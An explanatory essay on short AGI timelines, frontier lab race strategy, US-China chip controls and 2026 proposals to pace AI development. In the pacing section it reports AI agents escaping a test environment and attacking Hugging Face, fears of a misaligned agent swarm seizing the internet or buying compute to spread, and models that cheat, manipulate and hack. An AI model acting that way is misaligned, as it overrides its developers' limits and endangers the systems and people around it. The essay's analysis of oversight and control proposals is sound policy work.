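# Short AGI Timelines, Frontier Lab Strategy and International Competition

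## What an AGI timeline is and how it can change a strategy

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when such AI will arrive, and a short timeline is one that gives it at least a 50% chance of arriving within about five years. By April 2025, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, according to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of how the technology might develop. Believing in a short timeline can change choices that companies and governments face now, such as whether to hurry or hold back, what to spend on safety, and whether to let China buy advanced chips.

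A fairly small group of organisations makes most of these choices. The best-known American frontier labs, companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day, are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Their Chinese counterparts include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI. All of them depend on compute, the chips and running time needed to train and use AI, so chip makers such as Nvidia in the US have a large stake in the debate. The US government decides what those chip makers may sell abroad, while the Chinese government decides how hard to push its own industry. Export controls are government limits on selling advanced chips, or the machines that make them, to named countries. The Biden administration imposed expansive controls on China in October 2022. By late November 2026, according to a Verge report relayed by AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), Nvidia had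 stopped selling AI chips to China and, after Washington tightened its restrictions, had also halted shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia.

### How far the date moves with the definition

Anyone who forecasts AGI has to decide what would count as AGI, and definitions vary widely. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the threshold at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems from 0 to 100% with tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets a much higher threshold, requiring a system to be at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain and able to pursue complex goals by itself over long periods. The first definition leaves out this autonomy, which matters a lot for strategy because a system that does well on exams but can't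 run a project would probably not shift the balance of power between countries.

Superintelligence is a higher bar again: AI far better than the best humans in nearly every field.

A few writers hold that AGI has already arrived, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung mention in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that the systems of 2024 and 2025 were not AGI, even by the well-educated-adult standard, because their abilities were so uneven, with strong knowledge but severe deficits in areas such as storing long-term memories.

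The clearest evidence of how much a question's wording affects forecasts comes from a survey whose dates are now outdated. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues polled 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but they did not give the same odds for every *occupation* until 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues could not explain the 69-year gap. The form of the question also affected the task date. People who named the year by which they saw a 50% chance put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for set years put it 34 years away.

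*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a survey conducted in April and May 2026. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts' median forecast for AGI was 2050, but their median for AI that completes eight-hour programming tasks four times out of five was 2030. The 2050 forecast covers only futures in which most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Including the other 20% would make the even-odds date later than 2050.

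The concept is still useful. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can sensibly rope up for it while still in the valley, even though nobody will be able to say which step took them into it.

### Median, most likely year and tail

Strictly speaking, a timeline is a probability distribution over dates. A single year quoted from it leaves most of it out.

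In the simplest case, someone believes that AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in any given year, if it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after *n* years is then 0.8ⁿ. That is 51% after three years and 41% after four, so the median, the point with even odds on either side, is a little over three years. The most likely single year is the first, at 20%. The second year has a 16% chance, which is 20% of the remaining 80%, and each later year has less. A median of about three years is a short timeline, but this person still gives a 33% chance that AGI takes more than five years and an 11% chance that it takes more than ten.

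The example has another odd property. After each uneventful year this forecaster is exactly where they began, with a median three years ahead. From outside it looks like someone forever postponing a prediction, although their view hasn't changed at all. (A forecaster who is simply wrong looks just the same, so it takes other evidence to tell them apart.)

Real distributions are usually more lopsided than this one. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) forecast when an "Automated Coder" would arrive, defined as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Eli Lifland's median was January 2030. Lifland's 10% point was June 2027, about two and a half years before the median, and the 90% point was October 2070, about four decades after it.

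News reports have mixed up these numbers. The year in the title of *AI 2027* was the most likely year for AGI when the scenario came out. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote it, had a median of 2028, and his co-author Lifland had a median of 2031. When the group released a new model, The Guardian, The Independent and others compared the old most likely year with the new model's output at its median settings, and reported a delay. Kokotajlo's median for AGI did move, from 2028 to the end of 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, but counting from 2027 makes the delay look longer than it was.

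The spread of a timeline forecast may matter more to a government than its central estimate. One of Kokotajlo's distributions, divided by US presidential term in the discussion of *Broad Timelines*, gives a 28% chance of transformative AI in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later still. No single plan suits all four periods. Ord advises preparing for the whole range, including through slow projects that would help only if AGI comes late. One commenter agreed that the range is wide but thought most people should still focus on early arrival, because it is riskier and preparation for it tends to remain useful if AGI comes later.

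The date AGI arrives also depends partly on how people respond to the forecast. Lifland and colleagues assume in their forecasts that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible and that no government steps in to slow it. If a short timeline persuades the labs to slow down, AGI may well arrive later than forecast without the forecast having been wrong.

### Takeoff, leads and decisive advantage

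The date AGI arrives does not determine how quickly superintelligence follows. Takeoff, the period between AI that automates AI research and superintelligence, could be fast or slow. The argument for a fast takeoff, set out by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, rests on recursive self-improvement, in which people use AI to build more capable AI, then use that AI to build the next. The supply of skilled human researchers now limits the pace of progress. Once AI does most of the research, that limit would disappear, and each improvement would speed up the next. Shortages of chips or energy could still slow progress, though AI might help to ease those too.

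The median researcher surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2023 gave a 10% chance that AI vastly better than humans in all professions would follow within two years of machines outperforming people at every task, and a 60% chance that it would follow within thirty. In practical terms, disagreement over this interval is wider than most disagreements over the arrival date. The AI Futures Project considers takeoff at least as important to forecast as the arrival date, and notes that it gets far less attention.

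A lead matters more in a fast takeoff. A lead is the time a follower needs to match what the leader can do now. Suppose one lab is six months ahead, and its AI then makes research ten times faster. The follower still reaches that point six months later, but by then the leader has made progress that would have taken five years at the old pace. If research speeds up only slightly, the follower faces much the same gap as before, and may narrow it through espionage or distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

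A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to give its holder lasting dominance over all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum adopt, uses the phrase "complete world domination". A country could be well ahead in AI, and richer for it, without coming close to that. Sceptics doubt that even superintelligence would give a country such an advantage. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that nuclear-armed states could find countermeasures that would be hard for any AI to overcome.

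### From forecast to strategy

The case for racing joins these ideas into a chain:

1. AGI is near.
2. Takeoff will be fast.
3. The first to arrive gains a lasting advantage.
4. A rival is close behind.
5. So speed matters more than caution.

The first link makes AGI urgent, since few governments would reorganise policy around a technology due in 2090. The second makes a lead of months worth competing for. The third turns a commercial contest into one that a country can lose permanently, and the fourth means that someone else could win if it waits. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add an easily missed assumption, that it matters a great deal who wins. The usual fear is that an authoritarian state would use the advantage to entrench its rule worldwide. Anyone who accepts all of this will conclude that their country should avoid rules that slow its own labs and should try to slow its competitor's.

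American policy followed this logic for a while. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Transformer article critical of the race story, reports that short timelines, fast takeoffs and decisive strategic advantage became popular ideas in Washington after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and that policy settled on chips as the way to hold China back. The October 2022 chip export controls came a month before ChatGPT, so excitement over chatbots can't explain them, though Transformer reports that worry about AGI was already part of the motive.

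The last step, from having a close rival to choosing speed over caution, has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other side does, each side does better by racing, but both would be better off if neither raced. The first two columns of numbers below give one side's payoffs as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set them. The other two show a variation in which any race carries a risk of losing control of the AI. That risk lowers everyone's payoff by three points, including that of a country that held back.

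| One side's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races | Rival holds back, shared risk counted | Rival races, shared risk counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Race | 4 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

Only the order of the numbers matters, and the order changes. Racing is still the better reply to a rival who races, but holding back is now the better reply to one who holds back. So each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, which makes assurances between them much more valuable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and argue that a country's own conduct affects whether its opponent races.

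People who expect AGI at about the same time can still disagree about strategy. Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance" camp and an "extinction" camp that largely share an expected pace of progress but disagree about whether the builders of superintelligence will be able to control it. The dominance camp believes they will, so it wants to arrive first, while the extinction camp believes nobody is on track to control it and sees no benefit in arriving first. Rendall and colleagues treat the prospect of a rapid jump to superintelligence as a reason not to start a race, because the United States might lose the race, set off a war, or lose control of the technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from similar fears in 2024. He argued that America should get well ahead so that it can use part of its lead to work on safety when the dangerous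 period comes.

If policymakers don't expect AGI soon, their strategy can change even while the rivalry with China continues. Several officials in the Trump administration reject the idea that AGI is imminent. Transformer observes that without that finish line, there is less reason to cut off China's chip supply, and winning comes to mean that as much of the world as possible runs on American hardware and software. On that view, selling a chip to China can count as a gain. The restrictions behind Nvidia's halt in Southeast Asia show that this view has not prevailed.

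Four positions have formed around these links. One is that the United States should reach AGI first. Another is that it should keep its lead over China while deliberately slowing, but not stopping, the growth of frontier capabilities at home, which supporters call pacing. A third is that there should be an agreement with China before anyone goes much further. The fourth is that AGI is further off than the labs say, and that the country that uses AI most widely will win the contest. The four camps disagree about how near AGI is, whether a close race erodes caution, whether export controls take effect in time, whether China is in the same race, and how much delay a lead allows.

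## The case for getting there first

Some people argue that if AGI is near, democracies must reach it before authoritarian states do, largely because they fear permanent dictatorship. Dictators have always depended on other people, including soldiers who may refuse to fire on a crowd and generals who may plot a coup. If AI could do the work of soldiers, police and censors, a government that controlled it would need hardly anyone's cooperation to watch and punish the whole population. It might also be able to extend its rule abroad if its AI was far better than other countries'.

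The rest of the argument is about safety. Building AI smarter than people is dangerous whoever does it, and at some point the builders may need to stop for months to check that they can control what they have made. A country with a large lead can pause without being overtaken, but one with a rival close behind probably won't. On this view, people who worry about losing control of AI should want a lead too. This assumes that the leader is more careful than its rival and will use the extra time for safety.

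### The argument in 2024 and 2025

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series. The chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but its equipment was 20 to 30 years behind. The American-led coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could produce a similar mismatch, because billions of AI researchers would make a century of military progress in under a decade.

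The argument depends on that acceleration. A century of progress in a decade is ten times the normal pace, so a two-year lead would equal about 20 years of ordinary progress, the low end of the Gulf War gap. At the normal pace, the lead would equal only two years of progress, too little to win a war in 100 hours.

Aschenbrenner thought China was still in contention. Its models were then at best level with those of second-tier American labs, but he expected Beijing to mobilise once it saw what AGI would mean. It could then build power stations and data centres faster than the US, and steal the algorithms from poorly guarded American labs. He dismissed a safety treaty as unstable because a country that secretly broke it might gain a decisive advantage within months.

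Aschenbrenner's plan was for the US to win first and negotiate afterwards. Once China could see it was going to lose, the US would offer it a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI. Until then, the lead would give the US time for safety work. He imagined a six-month delay for this in the middle of takeoff. If its rival kept going, a country two months ahead would be four months behind after the delay, while a country two years ahead would still lead by eighteen months.

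Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a related plan in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. In this "entente strategy", a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use military superiority to pressure them while offering more and more countries a share of AI's benefits in exchange for their support, until the remaining adversaries were better off giving up the contest. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991" in which democracies keep the upper hand, and thought uncensored AI could help dissidents oppose the remaining autocracies.

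That last hope conflicts with any offer to Beijing. Aschenbrenner's deal promised non-interference, whereas Amodei's plan, if it works, may end with the Communist Party losing power. Anders Corr, a supporter, wrote in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (2025) that under the plan China would get AI-enhanced goods and services if it stopped its aggression towards Taiwan and other neighbours, and AI would then defeat its censorship so that its citizens could build a democratic movement. A Chinese government that expected the second stage would have little reason to accept the initial trade.

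In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek came close to the American frontier in some respects, at lower cost. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that this made chip controls more important. He wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get the chips, the world would be "unipolar" for at least a while, and recursive self-improvement might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. If China did get them, Amodei doubted the two sides would stay level, since China could devote more of its talent and capital, and a larger industrial base, to military uses.

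### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published on 14 May, is the most detailed recent version of this case. Anthropic expects transformative AI, a "country of geniuses in a data center", to arrive by 2028. It argues that the political system in which the best AI is built will shape the rules for everyone, and that elected governments should therefore be the ones to shape them. China is its main concern because it is the only country besides the US with well-funded, highly skilled labs pursuing frontier AI.

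Anthropic thinks compute will largely decide the outcome. More chips let a lab run more experiments, which turn up better algorithms, and models increasingly help to build their successors. A lead in chips therefore grows into a lead in everything else. The paper cites an analysis putting Huawei's total output of computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. (Aschenbrenner had thought that China's home-made chips would probably be good enough, and that electricity would be the tighter limit.)

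Despite this gap, Anthropic put the American lead in models at "at least several months". It attributes some of that closeness to Chinese talent and much of the rest to two workarounds. Chinese labs smuggle chips or rent them in foreign data centres, and they distil American models by using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect their answers. Anthropic says the US and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stop both. The two scenarios describe 2028 with and without that effort.

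| | Washington closes the gaps | Washington leaves the gaps or loosens controls |
|---|---|---|
| Models | The US is 12 to 24 months ahead and pulling away. China matches America's 2028 models in 2029 or 2030. | China is a few months behind and closing in. |
| Use at home | Wide adoption brings record American growth. | China puts slightly weaker models to better economic and military use. |
| World market | Most countries run on American AI. Chinese firms sell to a few autocracies. | Cheap Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread, especially in poorer countries. |
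| Cyber conflict | Defenders in democracies shrink China's footholds in their networks. | Chinese hackers get into more critical infrastructure. |
| Diplomacy | The US has leverage to bring Beijing into talks on AI. | Beijing has more influence over how others use AI. |

Anthropic asks the government for three things. First, it wants tighter chip controls, including rules on foreign data centres and chip-making equipment, and more money for enforcement. Existing law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. The House of Representatives voted 369–22 in January 2026 to cover remote access too, but the Senate had not passed the bill when the paper came out. Second, Anthropic wants Congress to clarify that distillation attacks are illegal and make it easier for labs to share intelligence about them. Finally, it wants the government to promote exports of American AI so that other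 countries do not build on Chinese systems.

It also supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, and predicts that these talks will go better if the US has a large lead. It warns that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models without proper safety measures and make governments reluctant to regulate.

The 12-to-24-month figure is Anthropic's judgement, not a calculation from the compute gap, and it depends on controls taking effect before 2028, which critics dispute. The choice of scenarios also makes the argument more persuasive. Neither scenario includes China catching up despite tighter controls, or an American lab winning and then losing control of its own AI. Anyone who thinks either outcome is likely will find the choice between the scenarios less clear than it looks.

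### What a lab would do differently

The most obvious thing the argument supports is building more data centres. OpenAI used it to ask for help with that and a good deal else. In March 2025 Christopher Lehane (2025), the company's vice president of global affairs, sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan, warning that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". He gave rivalry with China as a reason to:

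- override state AI laws for companies that join a voluntary federal scheme, since American firms would bear the cost of the 781 state bills already proposed that year and Chinese firms largely would not;
- protect the right to train on copyrighted work, because Chinese developers would use it anyway;
- speed up permits for power lines and data centres;
- get AI into federal agencies faster.

Google's submission largely echoed OpenAI's, according to ETCentric's *OpenAI and Google Press for Relief on Copyright, State Laws* (2025).

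Lehane's October 2025 submission focused on electricity. China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the US added 51, a difference Lehane called the "electron gap". He asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year, about double what the US added in 2024. At the time, OpenAI's Stargate sites amounted to nearly seven gigawatts of planned capacity and more than $400 billion of investment over three years.

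These requests don't all follow from a belief that AGI is near. Lehane noted that a transmission line can take ten years or more, which is too long to help anyone who expects AGI by 2028. Gas turbines beside the data centre would make more sense on that timeline, and OpenAI was also using them. Looser copyright and state laws would help its business whenever AGI arrived.

The argument also gives labs some reason to release models quickly. Sales pay for chips, and Anthropic thinks the US needs a lead in adoption and exports as well as in the models themselves. But a lab can develop a capability first without selling it to everyone. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities and chain them into attacks by itself. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to selected partners so that they could secure their systems. The Firefox browser's developers fixed more security bugs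 in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, Anthropic says, Beijing could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure.

Mythos is the best concrete evidence for getting there first, because defenders gained from it. It supports training models quickly but releasing them slowly.

### How the argument reached Washington

American companies were warning about a race with China well before most of Washington took AGI seriously. In 2017 China announced that it aimed to be a world leader in AI by 2030. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that year that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting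 technologies such as facial recognition would make American firms fall behind Chinese ones.

The defence contractors Scale AI and Palantir pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China, and both won large contracts. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment. Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission, was one of several people behind the chip controls of October 2022.

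In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, endorsed the AGI version of the argument. Its leading recommendation was a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, with the aim of reaching AGI first.

Donald Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by claiming that the US is in a race for "global dominance" in AI, which it hopes to win through wide use of American technology. The plan calls for fewer regulations, faster construction, less state lawmaking and quicker government purchasing. OpenAI had asked for versions of all four in March, but its submission may not be why the plan includes them, since Trump's advisers had their own reasons to want them.

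Companies have used the same argument against safety rules. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a Californian bill requiring safety tests on powerful models before release, would give China the lead. In August 2025 the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund called Leading the Future. It raised more than $100 million to back candidates friendly to the industry and oppose policies that, in its words, "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

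### Objections and replies

Proponents of a lead often don't make clear what it would be a lead in. Amodei wrote of "a clear advantage" without giving its size. Aschenbrenner compared a two-year lead with a two-month one, but also thought a few months might be decisive if takeoff was fast. Anthropic does define its figure of 12 to 24 months, as the time before China has similar capabilities, but it doesn't say how anyone would test for similarity, and it concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster. A defender can fairly reply that a lead is worth seeking whether it is six months or nine. But that reply works less well for deciding how much of the lead to spend on safety, because a government that thinks it is a year ahead and is really three months ahead could lose the lead by pausing.

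Other critics, such as Fearon, cite countermeasures and nuclear weapons as reasons to doubt that better models would bring military dominance. Amodei answered both points in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He argued that countermeasures good enough to stop powerful AI would require comparable AI, so a country that was far behind could not rely on them. He also suggested that powerful AI might weaken nuclear deterrence by tracking submarines or attacking the satellites that detect launches. Or it might take over a country through surveillance and propaganda, without ever creating a moment when a nuclear response would make sense. Amodei admitted that all of this may prove infeasible, but thought the stakes were too high to count on that.

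His reply shows that the deterrent might fail, but not that a leader could count on beating it. The case is strongest for software. Anthropic thinks a military could start using a new hacking or targeting capability within weeks, and Mythos makes that believable. Drones and missile interceptors need factories, and China has a larger industrial base, as Amodei himself pointed out. According to a paper on AI and international security on OpenAI's website, general-purpose technologies and long-run economic strength have often mattered more to the balance of power than particular weapons. If AI follows that pattern, a year's lead in models would help its holder but would not decide the balance of power.

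The race story also benefits the companies that tell it. Transformer's history gives plenty of reason for suspicion. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund shortly after his essays came out. It invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. Anthropic would gain from a crackdown on labs that copy its models.

Self-interest doesn't make the argument false, but a bigger weakness is that the same argument can support opposite policies. Anthropic cites China as the reason to stop chip sales, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Amodei has likened Nvidia's reasoning to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. Both companies say they want America to win, so choosing between their policies requires evidence about the effects of chip sales.

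*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that describing AI as a struggle for national survival helps cause one. Aschenbrenner expected China to mobilise anyway, once it saw AI automating software engineers and earning enormous sums. Even if he is right, American rhetoric could make matters worse. When the Action Plan came out, a participant at a meeting in Shanghai said that its opening line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one anecdote, but it comes from the people Anthropic hopes to engage.

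The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the entente strategy is fundamentally flawed and against US security interests, whatever one's politics. Even if it works, the winners may abuse their power, a risk Amodei takes seriously. His 2026 list of those who might use AI to seize power puts China first, but also includes democracies and AI companies. He wants firm bans on domestic mass surveillance and propaganda, and public scrutiny of companies like his own. Those limits would need to be in place before anyone wins, but the argument for speed gives everyone a reason to delay them.

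A lead over China may also fail to make American labs slow down. In Anthropic's good scenario, several labs share the frontier and all of them are American. Each lab's closest competitor would then be another American lab, perhaps only weeks or months behind, and a two-year lead over China would not relieve that pressure. If the US is to use part of its lead for safety, something has to make its labs slow down together. Amodei has since moved in this direction. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Jordan Ryan, 2026) reports that by June 2026 he was calling for governments to have the power to block models that independent testers judge too dangerous.

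## The case for slowing down at home while keeping the lead

In 2026 many of the people building frontier AI began asking to build it more slowly, because they thought AI might soon do most AI research itself and doubted that anyone would know how to control the results by then. Whether a short timeline is a reason to hurry or to slow down depends on which danger is greater, someone else reaching AGI first or running out of time for safety work.

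Supporters of this position want rules that require all American labs to slow down together without stopping training, and export controls that keep China from using the extra time to catch up.

### How the labs came to ask for limits

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared the slow pace of political institutions to that of Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. By contrast, he wrote, AI could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years earlier, and now wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies.

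The next month, 1,386 employees of frontier labs signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. They said that the leading companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing AI development, but left open when to use them.

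Some signatories added personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, thought pacing would work only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse.

OpenAI's leaders became more explicit in September. On the 3rd the company released GPT-6 Astra, and its executives talked openly about having reached AGI, which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Three days later it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". The same day its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend) and monitoring well enough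 to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, described agents that might earn money, buy their own computing power and spread beyond human control. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) titled their account of that week *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

### Amodei's September essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). That speedup is far short of a runaway process, and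 Amodei accepted in November that models could not yet build their successors without people, though he thought they might soon be able to.

His second reason was an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the whole internet.

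Amodei thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense at the time because nobody had a good use for the extra months. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can cheat, manipulate and hack, so researchers can observe those faults directly and test remedies. He believes an extra year or two, spent well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

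This is a good answer to the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't settle when to slow down. Next year's models would be better subjects for research than this year's, so the same reasoning could always justify waiting a little longer. Amodei also needs to show that dangerous capabilities are close, and he relies on the acceleration and the incident to do so.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

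1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier lab gives outside specialists, such as METR's, the kind of continuing access that employees have. They check that the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
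3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The other two steps partly depend on it, since a lab has little reason to hold back if it can't tell whether its competitors are holding back too.

Within a day the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with the call for a slowdown, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Sam Altman supported independent auditors and shared standards but insisted that pacing does not mean stopping.

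### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Donald Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories promised internal controls on their frontier systems, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia attended the White House meeting, and describes four layers of oversight with both internal and external audits. Amodei says the Accord also advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

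The Accord is voluntary, and Kanchwala noted in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules, although the White House was considering giving it legal force. Audits and board oversight may make a lab more careful, but neither limits how fast it can develop AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

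### Five rules and a waiting period

Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November with an outline for a federal law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay, explains that they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. **Risk assessment.** A lab would assess the risks whenever it started training a frontier model or using one internally, as well as before release. It would also have to disclose serious incidents.
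2. **Testing and auditing.** The government, or testers it licenses, would examine models and could block both releases and internal training.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** The September proposal would become a legal duty.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A lab would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Once models reached set capability thresholds, a lab could not train or deploy them without matching gains in safety and security.

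Much of the case for slowing down concerns what happens inside a lab, because of the worry about AI self-improvement. A model can speed up research for months before any customer sees it, and a law covering only releases would not apply during that time.

Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for the fourth rule. Suppose a lab's researchers are using Model A when they finish training the much better Model B on 1 March. Under a 60-day rule, they would have to keep using A for capabilities research until 30 April. After that, B could help build Model C, and the wait would start again once C was trained. The version Anthropic has adopted for itself lets staff use a new model for safety and security work immediately.

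The wait limits how often one model can help build the next. Even if training took no time, a 60-day wait would allow at most six new models in a year, and a 90-day wait at most four. Without the rule, the only limit would be training time, which better AI might keep shortening. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

An obvious weakness of the rule is that research continues with a model only slightly worse than the new one. For this reason, Gould and Bostock (2026) argue in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the rule would gain much less time than the year or two Amodei hopes for.

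Anthropic's own experiment is shorter, with a 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier. That would allow up to 26 links a year. The company has also put off its next big training run and moved staff to safety work. The Straits Times treats the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of the pressure on labs from investors and competitors. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After reading the new essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 85 km/h would have been a fairer figure than 50.

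### A ceiling instead of a speed limit

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would have to show that their safeguards work before crossing each limit. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

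Amodei's waiting period limits how quickly AI improves but not, in principle, how far it can eventually go. Altman and Brockman want to limit how far AI gets ahead of humans. They argue that something vastly beyond human understanding may be beyond human control even if it is perfectly aligned, so solving alignment would not be enough to justify removing the limit.

A ceiling needs a ruler, and OpenAI had proposed one eight days earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. If *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the word fragment that actually came next, then over *N* fragments:

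loss = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*, and perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the correct fragment a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Pachocki believes that most of a modern system's intelligence comes from learning to predict, and that other techniques mainly harness it.

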